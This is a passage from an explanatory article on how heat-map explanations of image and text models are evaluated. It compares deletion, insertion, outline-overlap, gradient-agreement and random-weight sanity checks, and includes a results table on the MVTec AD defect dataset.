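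Deleting words has the same weakness. A sentence without its verb is odd, and the model's reaction to it may have little to do with the verb's role in the original. Serrano and Smith's rescaling reduces the problem inside the network, but it can't help when the test changes the input itself. ROAR, one of the evaluation methods Sarpong and Commey survey, retrains the model on inputs with the highlighted parts removed, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. But the test then measures what the retrained model can do without those parts rather than what the original model used.

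### Two yardsticks, opposite rankings

The audit repeated its comparison on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of products and materials such as carpets and metal nuts, some of them damaged. The networks, pretrained on ordinary photographs, had to classify each item as defective or not. Because people have outlined the damage in these photographs, a second test can measure the overlap between the bright area and the outline, calculated as the area they share divided by the area covered by either. Insertion, the reverse of deletion, adds the brightest pixels to an empty picture, and a higher score is better.

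| Network | Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Overlap (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | Rollout | 0.770 | 0.855 | 0.244 |
| ViT-Tiny | RISE | 0.656 | 0.792 | 0.116 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.909 | 0.102 |
| Swin-Tiny | RISE | 0.709 | 0.927 | 0.162 |
| ResNet18 | Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.846 | 0.133 |
| ResNet18 | RISE | 0.886 | 0.905 | 0.165 |
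| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.944 | 0.141 |
| DenseNet121 | RISE | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.206 |

Across the networks, rollout now has the worst deletion score of the built-in methods and the best overlap. Deletion and overlap also rank two methods in opposite orders on each of the four networks. On ViT-Tiny, RISE has a better deletion score than rollout but worse overlap. On the other three, Grad-CAM has a better deletion score than RISE but worse overlap. Insertion also contradicts deletion on three of the four networks.

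Deletion may be especially unreliable here because a black patch on a photograph of a carpet can itself look like damage. The probability of "defective" therefore may not fall when the patch covers the real damage. This could explain some of the very high deletion scores, though the audit doesn't test it. The results also come from one training run per network and 200 pictures, so small differences mean little, but most of the reversals are too large to dismiss for that reason.

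One possible explanation, given in the audit, is that rollout's map covers the damage but doesn't rank the pixels by how much the network's output depends on them. If so, someone judging the heat maps by eye would prefer the ones that did worst on deletion.

### Outlines reward plausible maps

A map's overlap with the object's outline measures plausibility, because a network may rely on the background instead of the object. A high score is evidence of faithfulness only if we already know that the network relies on the object, which is often what we wanted to learn from the map.

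The audit counts the brighter half of each heat map as highlighted, so if the damage covers 5% of a photograph, even a perfect map scores at most 0.05/0.50 = 0.10. The scores in the table therefore depend heavily on how large the defects are, and they cannot safely be compared with overlap scores from other studies.

Researchers can also train a model to get high overlap. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, added a penalty to the training of image models:

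penalty = average brightness of the heat map outside the outline − average brightness inside it

On photographs of pets, the overlap for a Vision Transformer reached 80% when the target regions came from outlines, but only 3% when they came from another model. These heat maps were made with Grad-CAM, but the same approach would work with rollout, which *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* already uses in a training loss. Once a model has been trained to optimise overlap, overlap is not independent evidence for its heat maps.

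Hundal and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness separately, as how much the highlighted regions influence the model's decision. They report that it improved by more than 35% over earlier methods. So training for overlap can make a model rely more on the region inside the outline, but a separate test is needed to show this.

### Gradients are a disputed reference

Many evaluations of attention, including Abnar and Zuidema's, measure success by agreement with gradients. Jain and Wallace also used gradients, but say they don't consider them the ground truth. They computed gradients with the attention weights held fixed, but got similar results when they deleted words, which lets the weights change.

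Other attribution methods also often disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six of them by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. By that standard, rollout's correlation of 0.54 with gradients on the verb task is neither unusually high nor unusually low, though this is only a rough guide because the models and tasks differ. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet even a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

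Gradients can still be useful. In Jain and Wallace's recurrent networks, gradients and word deletion agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Two measures that work differently but give similar rankings are better evidence than one alone, though both can underrate the same words. When either of two words is enough for a prediction, as with "great" and "amusing" in the earlier example, the gradient at each word may be as small as the effect of deleting it.

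### Random weights as a minimum check

Researchers can also test a heat map without a reference, by replacing the model's trained weights with random ones and computing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed such sanity checks for image models in 2018, and Sarpong and Commey list failing these checks among the known problems of attribution methods.

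Whether rollout passes this check depends on the model. Biccari and colleagues found that its ranking of blood measurements differed between trained and untrained models. But in a deep decoder, rollout puts almost all its weight on the first token, and randomizing the model's parameters would change that little.

Stretching the values for display can hide a failure. An untrained model's attention is close to even, so its rollout row is nearly flat. After stretching, two such rows that differ only in noise will look like different pictures. Comparing the numbers before stretching is safer.

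Passing the check is weak evidence that a map is accurate, because the check only tests whether training changes the map. A map can change completely with the weights and still highlight the wrong words. An accurate method can also fail. Chowdhury's untrained decoder was most sensitive to the first and last tokens, and its trained version kept a similar profile, so a method that produced similar maps of that profile for both models would be correct.
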